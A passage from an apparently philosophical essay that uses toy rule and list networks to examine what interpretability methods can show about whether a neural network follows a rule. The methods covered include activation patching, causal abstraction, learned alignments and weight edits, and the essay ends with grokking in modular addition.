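Ablating the letter unit for b gives a result that is harder to interpret, because both networks fail on the same 25 strings, those that begin with b. The rule network reads "bam" as "am" and leaves /b/ out of the other 24 strings too. In the list network, the string unit for "bam" receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the network is silent on "bam" and, for the same reason, on the other 24. An experimenter who only counted failures would credit the list network with a rule for b.

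Setting a unit to 0 can also put a network in a state it never normally enters, and its behaviour in that state may be weak evidence of how it works. In the two-unit network from the previous section, "bat" is (2, 0) and "bin" is (0, 2). Setting the first unit to 0 turns "bat" into (0, 0), which no word produces. Experimenters sometimes use a unit's average activation instead, but this can be just as artificial. The average for the letter unit b is 0.2, although its activation is always 0 or 1.

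Activation patching uses values that the network itself produces. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and stores an activation. She then runs it on a base input, replaces the corresponding activation with the stored one, and lets the computation continue. By repeating this at different locations, she can find where the network carries the information that makes the two outputs differ.

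A patch can show more than a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the first letter, from a network's activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt three conditions for a state to represent something: the state carries information about it, the system uses that information in its task, and the state could misrepresent it. A successful probe shows only that the first condition is met. If a patch from "den" makes the network read "bam" as "dam", the network also uses the information, and the patched state misrepresents the first letter as d. This partly explains what makes a state represent something for the system itself, an explanation Davies needed to deal with Heal's heart.

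### Causal abstraction

Patching can test a theory if the theory predicts the result of each patch. To make these predictions, the theory has to be an algorithm with variables that we can change. A simple algorithm for the strings has one variable for each of the three letters. If we run it on "bam" but give the first-letter variable the value it has for "den", the algorithm returns the pronunciation of "dam".

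An interchange intervention makes the corresponding change in the network. The experimenter runs the network on "bam" but replaces the activations of the five first-letter units with the activations they have on "den", leaving the other ten letter units alone. If the network also produces "dam", it passes the test for this pair of strings. This is the same operation as activation patching, as Geiger, Harding and Icard note, but here the algorithm specifies the exact output that should follow.

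*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines in general terms what it takes to pass every such test. It treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that calculates the variable's value from the values of other variables. In a network, the variables are the units and the mechanisms are the weighted sums.

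An alignment connects the two models. It assigns each variable in the algorithm its own set of units, with no unit in two sets, and it translates the activations of those units into values of the variable. It can leave some units out. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under this alignment if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every intervention i that the alignment can translate.

L is the network and H is the algorithm. On the left side, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result with τ. On the right side, we translate the intervention with ω, make it in the algorithm, and run the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if the two sides always give the same result. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this definition captures the idea behind older claims that a system implements a computation by mirroring the computation's causal structure. The definition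 is therefore a natural tool for testing Davies's constraint.

A standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four shapes, and the correct answer is "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for the second pair, and an output that compares them. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network, with numbers in place of shapes, that has two units for the first pair, x₁ and x₂. One calculates x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with zero. Either unit alone can be zero when the inputs differ, but both are zero only when x₁ = x₂, so the alignment assigns the first pair's variable to the two units together.

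*Causal Abstraction* works through a larger network that does the same task with three possible shapes. There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so a swap of one variable has 81² = 6,561 possible pairs of base and source. The researchers set the weights by hand to make the network match the algorithm, and it does on every swap.

Trained networks are rarely so tidy, and experimenters need a score for partial success. Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

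IIA = (1/n) × Σⱼ 1[N(bⱼ, sⱼ) = A(bⱼ, sⱼ)]

Here n is the number of swaps. N(bⱼ, sⱼ) is the network's output on base bⱼ when the units for the variable take their activations from source sⱼ, and A(bⱼ, sⱼ) is the algorithm's output after the same swap. The bracketed expression is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. When the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy.

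The score depends on which swaps the experimenter includes. The 125 strings allow 125² = 15,625 pairs of base and source. In 3,125 of these pairs, both strings have the same first letter, so swapping it should change nothing. An intervention that does nothing would therefore score 20 per cent on all the pairs, but zero if the experimenter uses only pairs with different first letters.

### Learned alignments

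Swapping whole units fails when the network spreads a variable over several units that also carry other variables. In the two-unit network, "bat" is (2, 0) and "pin" is (−2, 0). Swapping the first sound of "pin" into "bat" should give "pat", which is (0, −2). But if we copy the first unit from "pin", we get (−2, 0), which is "pin", and if we copy the second unit, nothing changes.

The swap works if we use the sum of the two activations, which carries the first letter, and their difference, which carries the rest. The sum and difference are both 2 for "bat" and both −2 for "pin". If we give "bat" the sum from "pin" and keep its own difference, the only activations that fit are (0, −2), the state for "pat".

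The right axes are easy to see in this example, but a computer has to search for them in a layer with thousands of units. Researchers used to try hand-picked alignments one after another. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) replaced this brute-force search with distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the layer's axes by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step error reduction used to train networks.

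The experimenter chooses a layer and decides how many of the rotated axes to swap. For each base and source, the program rotates both states, copies the chosen coordinates from the source into the base, and rotates the result back. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses the method to study how language models choose pronouns, gives a formula for this step. For one variable, it amounts to

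h_new = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source)

where h_base and h_source are the layer's activations on the two inputs, R is the rotation, P₁ keeps only the coordinates to be swapped, and P₀ keeps only the rest. The network finishes its calculation from h_new, and the program compares the output with the algorithm's prediction. It then adjusts R to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

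This method can find structure that a unit-by-unit search misses. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers could not align the algorithm with any sets of units in the middle layers of one network trained on hierarchical equality, but could align it after rotating the axes of a layer.

The search can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to find the carry in arithmetic on four-digit numbers. The researchers matched their problems so that swapping the carry should change just one digit of the answer. For example, nothing carries into the tens column in 1234 + 1123 = 2357, but a 1 does in 4519 + 2328 = 6847. If we copy that carry into the first problem, the answer should become 2367. An intervention that copied too much from the second problem would change other digits too and count as a failure.

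The researchers learned an alignment for two versions of a language model and tested it on held-out problems. One version gave the predicted answer in only 1.6 per cent of swaps, and the other in only 12.5 per cent. Scores on the problems used to choose the intervention were also low, at 3.1 and 9.4 per cent, so failure to generalise was not the main problem. The model might still have had a carry variable, stored at a place the researchers did not select, in several places at once, or in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

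*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the experimenter first proposes an algorithm and then searches for it in the network. Even if she finds it, another algorithm might fit just as well. For the question of tacit knowledge, the most important alternative is a list of individual cases.

### A look-up table that passes

Suppose we carry out the swap from "den" to "bam" in both networks. In the rule network, the active letter units are now d, a and m, and each activates its own sound, so the output is "dam". In the list network, the same three letter units are active. The string unit for "dam" receives 3 − 2 = 1 and the unit for "bam" falls to 2 − 2 = 0, so the output is again "dam".

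The list network passes because the swap only changes the key it uses to look up the answer. It has an entry for every combination of letters, including "dam", so it gives the predicted output for all 15,625 pairs. Its IIA for the first-letter variable is 100 per cent, the same as the rule network's. Similarly, changing the first letter of the word you look up in a printed dictionary takes you to a different page, even though the dictionary does not derive the meaning of "dam" from the letter d.

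A learned alignment can let the list pass even when the swap is made among the 125 string units, where no single unit stands for b. On "bam", one string unit is at 1 and the rest are at 0. The swap subtracts 1/25 from each of the 25 units for strings that begin with b, and adds 1/25 to each of the 25 units for strings that begin with d. The total input to the sound /b/ falls from 1 to 0, and the total input to /d/ rises from 0 to 1. Five of the b-strings and five of the d-strings have a in the middle, and five of each end in m, so the inputs to /a/ and /m/ don't change and the network outputs "dam".

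This works for any pair of first letters, and it can be done with a rotation of the 125 string units that gives each first letter its own axis. The experimenter would therefore find a perfect first-letter variable in a look-up table. IIA alone would not reveal the problem, but she might become suspicious if she examined the patched state, which includes small negative activations that these units never have in normal use.

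The test can't tell the networks apart because a mechanism in a causal model is defined as a function from some variables to another, and the 15 rules and the 125 entries define the same function from letters to sounds. If the algorithm has variables only for letters and sounds, both networks implement it. Quine's problem of extensionally equivalent theories arises again here, within the step from one variable to the next.

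One remedy is to test the list as a separate theory, with a variable for each of the 125 strings. The list network has a unit for each string, but the rule network's 15 letter units are too few, because an alignment assigns each variable its own units or axes. A large language model has room for many variables, so counting units or axes would not rule out a list there.

### Changing the mapping

A more direct test leaves the variable alone and changes what the network does with it. In the rule network, the letter unit b connects to the sound /b/, and the experimenter could move that connection to /p/. The network would then read "bam" as "pam" and "ben" as "pen", and all 25 strings that begin with b would change in the same way. In the list network, the corresponding connection runs from the string unit for "bam" to /b/, and moving it to /p/ would change only "bam".

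This is a weight edit. *Causal Abstraction* would class it as a soft intervention, which replaces the function that calculates a variable. The swaps described so far are all hard interventions, which fix a variable at some value. Each swap uses the value the variable has on the source input.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the contrast with a small circuit that solves hierarchical equality for inputs of 0 or 1. One component, B₂, is 1 if the third and fourth inputs are the same, and 0 if they differ. Fixing B₂ at 1 cuts it off from both inputs. If we instead replace its rule with "and", so that it is 1 only if both inputs are 1, B₂ still depends on the same inputs, and its value changes only when both are 0. The circuit's final output therefore changes for exactly four of its 16 possible inputs. These four cases depend on the rule that B₂ follows, and no single swap of its value would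 change the output for only these four.

Finding a variable in a network is different from finding a rule that operates on that variable. An interchange intervention can show that a network has a state for the first letter and uses it to choose a pronunciation, but not whether one mechanism turns b into /b/ in all 25 strings or 25 mechanisms each do so once. Lam's argument also depends on this distinction. The letter unit for b has a clear interpretation in both networks, but only one of them has a component that carries out the rule for b.

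To test the rule, the experimenter also has to make the edit after the network has identified the letter and before it selects the sound. Suppose she instead changed how the two networks recognise letters, so that a written b activated the letter unit for p. Both would read "bam" as "pam", and their readings of all 25 b-strings would change. This would not test the rule, because she would have changed the value of the first-letter variable and not the mapping from letters to sounds. A change after the sound units would not test it either, for the same reason that Ben's lips do not give him a rule for b.

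In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand which connection to change, so researchers usually specify a new output for one case, use a program to find a weight change that produces it, and then test related cases. Budding cites an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. Afterwards, the model also generated text in which someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate, although the edit did not mention the gate. This resembles Davies's test of revision, except that the experimenter changes the system directly instead of relying on it to revise itself.

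### Coverage and selectivity

Two measures describe how closely the effects of an edit match a rule. Coverage is the share of the rule's cases that change as predicted, and selectivity is the share of the other cases that stay the same. If D(r) is the set of cases whose derivation uses rule r, then

coverage = (cases in D(r) with the predicted new output) / (all cases in D(r))

selectivity = (cases outside D(r) with the same output as before) / (all cases outside D(r))

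For the rule about b, D(r) contains 25 strings, and 100 strings lie outside it. A case counts towards coverage only if its whole output is correct. If the edit turned "bam" into "pim", "bam" would not count, because the first sound would be correct but the second would be wrong.

The table compares the two networks with a trained network in which different rules share some weights. The figures for this overlapping network are invented. In each case, the experimenter chooses an edit that turns "bam" into "pam".

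| Network | b-strings that change as predicted | Coverage | Other strings that stay the same | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule network | 25 of 25 | 100% | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| List network | 1 of 25 | 4% | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Overlapping network (invented figures) | 20 of 25 | 80% | 85 of 100 | 85% |

Neither measure is enough by itself. An edit that made every string begin with /p/ would have perfect coverage, but its selectivity would be only 25 per cent, since only the 25 other strings that already begin with p would stay the same. An edit that had no effect would have perfect selectivity but no coverage. Adding cases that no one expected to change can also inflate selectivity, so a fair test includes close neighbours, such as strings that begin with p or d, or that end in "am".

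Coverage should also exclude the case the experimenter used to find the edit, because the edit was bound to succeed there. Without "bam", coverage is 24 out of 24 in the rule network, 0 out of 24 in the list network, and 19 out of 24 (about 79 per cent) in the overlapping network.

High scores on both measures still don't prove that the network has a rule. The experimenter could edit all 25 b-entries in the list network, moving one connection in each, and get 100 per cent for both coverage and selectivity. To tell the two networks apart, she can check whether any part of the edit changes "bam" without changing the other 24 strings. In the list network, each of the 25 changes affects only its own string. In the rule network, the edit has no such part, because every connection from a letter to a sound serves 25 strings. She must look only among connections the network already uses, because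 adding a new unit for "bam" could give even the rule network an exception.

The overlapping network's scores could arise in two ways. The network might use one mechanism for 20 of the b-strings and separate entries for the other five. Or a shared mechanism might contribute to all 25, while in five of them other connections favour /b/ strongly enough to outweigh the edit. The experimenter can distinguish these by strengthening the edit in small steps. If the five strings have separate entries, they will keep their old pronunciation however strong the edit becomes, but if they depend partly on the shared mechanism, they will change one by one as the edit pushes harder towards /p/. She would also need to check the 100 strings outside the rule, because a stronger edit may disturb more of them than the original 15, in which case selectivity would fall as coverage rose.

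## What intervention tests can and cannot establish

We built the two networks for the 125 strings ourselves, so we could tell when a test gave the wrong result. Researchers who study a trained network have to infer its algorithm from the results of their interventions. If several algorithms fit those results equally well, Quine's challenge applies to the network's internals too, even though causal evidence was supposed to answer it.

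### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests whether this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers chose two formulas for XOR and tried to align the intermediate steps of each with sets of units. They found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each formula. They also ran every circuit, or sub-network, on its own. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly, and the units in each of those 85 could be labelled as logic gates in about 536 ways, on average, that fitted their activations.

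Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one. The number of perfect alignments fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, though the effect levelled off after four gates.

These totals overstate the problem. For one XOR network, the researchers tried 56 formulas and found that four aligned with it, in a total of 12 ways. All four formulas compute whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is, then combine the answers. They differ only in which value is labelled 0 and which 1, and in whether they include a redundant step. Most of the remaining variety arises because two units both encode whether at least one input is 1, so either can fill that role. Quine wanted rivals that differ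 appreciably, and these don't. A duplicate state makes it unclear where the network stores a result, but not which results it computes.

The labelled circuits include a more serious disagreement. In one circuit, a unit is most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. The unit represents "not both" if we draw the line between 0 and 1 at an activation of −0.003, and "neither" if we draw it at 0.321. An interchange intervention might decide between these labels, because if the unit represents only "not both", it should make no difference whether we copy its activation from a run with no 1s or from a run with one. If both labels fail such tests, the unit may represent the number of 1s, in which case the mistake was to look only for variables with two values.

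Further causal facts can rule out algorithms that a smaller set allowed, but they are not guaranteed to leave only one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a given network and algorithm can be aligned in more than one way. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even exact agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

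*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But to claim tacit knowledge is to claim that a particular one of several workable theories matches the causes of the network's behavior, so finding an explanation that works is not enough. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this problem, because the smallest circuit that could compute XOR alone may not be the one that contributes most to the intact network's output.

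### Alignments that do the work themselves

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network that solves the same task, provided that the alignment can be any reversible function and a few other conditions hold. The main ones are that different inputs produce different states in every layer and that, for each output, every layer has some state that would produce it.

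Roughly, an unrestricted alignment can identify the inputs that produced the base and source states, then map each pair of inputs to a state that makes the network return what the algorithm would return after the swap. The alignment then contains List's table, so a perfect score is no evidence about how the network works.

The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also found high IIA in untrained networks. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence with the right name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. With flexible alignments, IIA reached 100 per cent on language models with random weights. On hierarchical equality, it reached over 80 per cent in an untrained network, where guessing would give about 50.

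Two of their other results are more encouraging. When they allowed only rotations of the axes, the IIA rose during training at roughly the same pace as the language model's own performance. The flexible alignments failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the sentences used to fit the alignments.

### A pathway that is normally dormant

Even an alignment restricted to a single direction can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a network with one input and three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, and unit 1 is not connected to the output.

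Suppose an experimenter runs the network on the input 1 and replaces the sum of units 1 and 2 with its value from a run on the input 5, leaving the difference between the two units unchanged.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run on 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Run on 1, sum of units 1 and 2 swapped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Run on 1, only unit 2 swapped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
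| Run on 1, only unit 3 swapped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The output changes to 5, as if the sum of units 1 and 2 carried the input to the output. But unit 1 cannot affect the output, and unit 2 never varies in normal use. The swap uses information from unit 1 to switch on unit 2, which activates a normally dormant pathway. The experimenter can detect this by swapping unit 2 alone, which changes nothing because unit 2 is 0 in both runs.

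Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such cases need not be illusions, because a network may store a real variable along a direction that partly overlaps with activity that later layers ignore. This is a reasonable point about location, since even in the small example the network carries its input forward through unit 3, and the experimenter is wrong only about where this happens.

In other cases the network may not have the variable at all. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that no competent English speaker follows, under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman are"). Using alignments only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found a direction in a language model that seemed to carry out this rule. One direction in the model's state separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another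 makes plural verbs more likely. The alignment joined these two directions, which the model itself does not connect.

The same thing can happen with a variable that researchers would expect to find. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit additions right, but rotations cannot locate a carry variable in it. More flexible alignments seemed to find one. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions their alignment had found, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. They could also use the direction that separates carries from non-carries to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which is hard to explain if the alignment had found the variable the model uses to carry a ten.

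Another check is to copy the whole state at the same place in the network, which involves no learned alignment. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found that learned directions often have a larger effect than the whole state that contains them. This is possible because the effects of the parts roughly add up. If one part moves the output by 3 and the whole moves it by 1, the rest must move it by about −2. Training an alignment to have the largest possible effect favours such directions, so a large effect is weak evidence that the experimenter has isolated a variable.

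In six models, they found 4,630 places where copying the whole state had no clear effect. At 4,300 of these, copying only a learned direction did have a clear effect. Comparing the two effects catches many inflated results, but it can miss a false variable whose effect is the right size. It misses the dormant pathway in the table, for example, because copying the whole state there also gives 5.

### States the network never enters

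The state (3, 2, 1) in the table never occurs in normal use, because unit 2 is always 0. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that swaps often create such states. Suppose all the states for one kind of input lie within a circle of radius r centred on the origin, with one at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is r√2 from the centre. They proved that enough swaps of single coordinates will lead outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also measured three common kinds of intervention on real models, and all three produced unnatural states.

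An unnatural state is harmless if the later layers respond to it as they would to a natural one. For example, a change in a direction that the next layer's weights map to zero has no effect on what that layer computes. An unnatural state is misleading if it activates a mechanism that normally does nothing. Such a state can also produce the predicted answer on the tested inputs while changing the network's behaviour on others, which the experimenter will miss unless she tests those too.

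Unnatural states can also cause false negatives. If a swap gives a mechanism an input far outside its usual range, the mechanism may fail even though it carries out the rule correctly in normal use. To reduce this risk, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that keeps swapped states close to natural ones, and in a language model with seven billion weights this did not reduce accuracy. Staying close to natural states is not a complete safeguard, however, because the directions that *Parasite Features* describes can both vary in normal use, and the swapped state may even be one that the network enters on other inputs.

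### Backup components

An ablation can also have no effect because another component takes over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer from a language model as it recalled facts increased the effect of another attention layer, which partly made up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation in several families of models after removing single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The compensation varied greatly between prompts, and was usually incomplete but sometimes overshot. One cause was the model's final normalisation, which rescales the state before the output, so removing one contribution can magnify the others.

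This matters for the mirror constraint because the backup may be organised differently from the mechanism it replaces. Suppose a network pronounces the 125 strings with Syst's letter rules but also contains List's 125 entries, which produce a sound only when the rules produce none. If an experimenter removes the rule for b, the entries take over and the network still reads all 25 b-strings correctly, so she might wrongly conclude that it had no such rule. If the network instead used the entries and kept the rules as a backup, removing the entry for "bam" would have no effect because the rules would take over, and she might wrongly conclude that the network did not use a list.

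She can measure what the rule normally contributes by removing it while holding the backup at its activation in the intact network. The backup was inactive there, so the network now fails on all 25 strings. She can also remove the rule and the entries together and compare the result with removing each alone. Both methods put the network in a state it would not enter by itself, so guarding against backups increases the risk from unnatural states. The results are more convincing if swaps between natural states support the same conclusion.

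### How well justified are the controls?

An alignment that can compute anything may succeed because of its own computation rather than the network's, so it should do no more with the state than the network's own mechanisms could. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of activations, so a linear alignment is a natural choice for a variable that one unit can read directly. But later layers can combine many units, and some contents have a nonlinear code. Choosing linear alignments is therefore partly a convention, or a guess about how the network represents things. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade an alignment's complexity against its accuracy, and they think the choice has to depend on the case.

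Untrained networks are a good test of a method because they have not learned the rule. If the method finds the rule in a network with random weights, finding it in a trained network is not evidence of learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to pictures of people, recommends comparing results with randomised networks but calls this a low bar. An experimenter can randomise a network in many ways, such as resetting one layer or using a checkpoint from early in training, and each comparison answers a different question. Subtracting the untrained score and calling the remainder knowledge is largely a convention. A result can beat the untrained baseline and still depend on a dormant pathway. The baseline also gives no reference for a particular place in the trained network,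 so Tanyel and Ayvaz prefer to compare with the whole state.

Alignments should be tested on held-out inputs because a rule applies to new cases, whereas an alignment that has memorised its training examples has no entry for them. The result can depend on what the experimenter counts as new. In the mango experiment, the flexible alignments worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names. For the rule about b, the experimenter should therefore hold out whole groups of strings, such as those that end in m, and not just a random tenth of the 125. Even then, the test only guards against a list in the alignment, and the network itself could still contain a list that covers every string.

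Networks built to contain a known algorithm address that problem, because the experimenter already knows the right answer. Researchers can compile a program into weights or train a network to follow a chosen algorithm, as Tanyel and Ayvaz mention. The rule network and the list network are small examples of the first kind. A good method should find the rule for b in the rule network but not in the list network, which IIA failed to do. Such networks are the best-justified control for comparing methods, but the results may not carry over to a language model, which may use representations that no one thought to build into the test network. A network trained to follow an algorithm may also contain others, as the XOR networks did, so the experimenter can be more certain of the right answer with compiled weights.

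### When a search finds nothing

When researchers fail to find a causal common factor, the network may not have one, but there are several other explanations.

The experimenter may have looked in the wrong place, such as a layer that the information has not yet reached, or used an alignment that was too simple. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for hierarchical equality that copies the first shape into a variable of its own, and got an IIA of about 50 per cent with every kind of alignment they tried. Further experiments suggested that the network encoded the first shape, but that even their most flexible alignment was not powerful enough to use it.

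Her description of the variable may also be wrong. A network could add correctly without a variable that means "carry the one", just as the unit in the XOR circuit could be counting 1s and so fail every test for a variable with two values. The failed searches for a carry in this and the previous section fit this explanation, but they also fit a carry in a nonlinear code. *Parasite Features* allows for the second possibility even though the carry it found was spurious. Finally, a backup may have hidden the effect of an ablation, or the network may have several copies of the mechanism, so changing one copy makes little difference.

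To show that a network lacks a rule, the experimenter has to find what it uses instead. In the list network, this means the 25 separate connections that lead to /b/ from the string units. She would also have to show that these connections do all the work. For a string c that begins with b, let T(c) be the total push towards /b/ from the part of the network between the letters and the sounds, and let L(c) be the share of the push that comes from mechanisms serving no other b-string. If the contributions add up, then

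L(c) / T(c) = 1 for every string c that begins with b

would leave nothing for a shared mechanism to contribute. In the list network the ratio is 1 for all 25 strings, and in the rule network it is 0. In the mixed network described earlier, whose shared mechanism provides 88 per cent of the push, it is 0.12, and the experimenter should not say that the network simply has a list.

The result would show that the network lacks a rule covering all 25 strings only if she had measured these contributions in normal use, with any backups held at their usual activations. If the ratio were below 1 for some of the strings, the network could still have a narrower rule. A mechanism that serves two or three strings would also lower the ratio without being a rule for b, so she would need to check how many strings each shared mechanism serves.

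In a large model, nobody can trace every contribution in this way, but a failed search is still evidence if the method would probably have found the rule had it been there. The experimenter can estimate that probability by building the rule into networks of similar size, in several different codes and with some backups, and running the same search on them. If the search finds the rule in 19 of 20 such networks but not in the model she is studying, the failure is fairly good evidence against a rule in any of those forms. If it finds the rule in only 5 of the 20, the failure is very little evidence.

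## Small networks trained on exactly specified rules

With arithmetic, an experimenter can write down the rule exactly and list every case it covers, so she knows which transitions would need a common cause. Researchers often use addition modulo n, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by n. A clock uses n = 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1.

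Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the others right too. This delayed success is known as grokking.

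### Adding angles

The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. If the numbers go round the circle k times, each step from one number to the next is an angle of w = 2πk/113, and k is called the frequency. The method has three steps:

1. Represent each number by its position on the circle, so that a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. Combine the two positions with the school formulas for the sum of two angles:
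   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

On a clock with 30° steps, 10 is at 300°, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, or (0, 1). The formulas give 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87 for the cosine and −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the sine. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, which is the position of 1. The neighbouring positions, 0 and 2, score almost as well. A second circle with 150° steps puts 0 and 2 far from 1, so adding the scores from both circles separates the correct answer more clearly from the others.

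| Candidate answer to 10 + 3 | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network used five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Of the 512 units in its feed-forward part, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle.

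Nanda and colleagues then kept only the contributions of these five frequencies to the output. The average error fell by 70 per cent, to about 7 × 10⁻⁸. A single wrong answer among the roughly 8,900 pairs left out of training would have made the average about a thousand times higher, so the five circles alone give the right answer for every one of those pairs. When they instead removed the directions through which the five circles affect the output, the error rose to 5.27, worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

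These causes mirror a theory that has an entry for each number, giving its position on each circle, and a rule for combining two positions. It resembles Evans's 21-axiom theory, which also has a separate axiom for combination. The entry for 7 applies to the 225 pairs that contain a 7, and the combining rule applies to all 12,769 pairs.

A rule that covers every case is hard to test. Selectivity can't be measured, because there are no other cases for an edit to leave alone, and the network as a whole trivially contributes to every answer. The ablations help because a look-up table would respond to them differently. Suppose a complete table gave the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0. Its output would be spread evenly over all 56 possible frequencies, so removing five of them would remove less than a tenth of the signal, and every answer would still be right.

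### From memorised pairs to a general mechanism

Earlier in training, the same network had relied on something much more like a list. To follow the change, Nanda and colleagues measured the network's error at each stage with only the five frequencies left in the output. At each stage they also measured its error on the training pairs with those five frequencies removed.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its error on both the training pairs and the other pairs hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies harmed its answers on the training pairs more and more. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised material faded and the error on the other pairs suddenly fell. The researchers attribute this clean-up to weight decay, which keeps pushing the weights towards zero during training.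 The circles solve the task with smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never generalised.

For about 8,000 passes, the network changed from something like Ben into something like Anna while its answers on the training pairs stayed the same. The change was in what caused those answers to conform to the rule. Quine doubted that there was any such difference between speakers who agree on every sentence, but here researchers measured one as it developed within a single network.

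The order of events also matters for Evans's evidence from learning. This network formed its general mechanism well before it could answer new sums. The memorised material was probably still interfering with its answers. Failure on new cases is therefore weaker evidence that a learner lacks a rule than it seems, at least while the learner is still in transition.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that the networks did not all use the same algorithm. One network, a standard transformer, added angles as described above, which they call the Clock algorithm. In another, they fixed the attention to give every position the same weight. This network also placed the numbers on circles but used the point halfway between the two numbers' points, which they call the Pizza algorithm.

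On the clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre at 15°, which is half the angle of the correct answer, 1. The midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1, such as 0 and 1, lies on the same line. Each answer has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza. To find the answer, the network only has to determine which slice the midpoint is in.

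The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the answers are 0 and 2. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but the signal is still weak for pairs that nearly are. The scores from one circle show the difference between the algorithms:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

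The extra factor is close to 1 when a and b are neighbours on the circle and close to 0 when they are nearly opposite. After isolating single circles in the Pizza network, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

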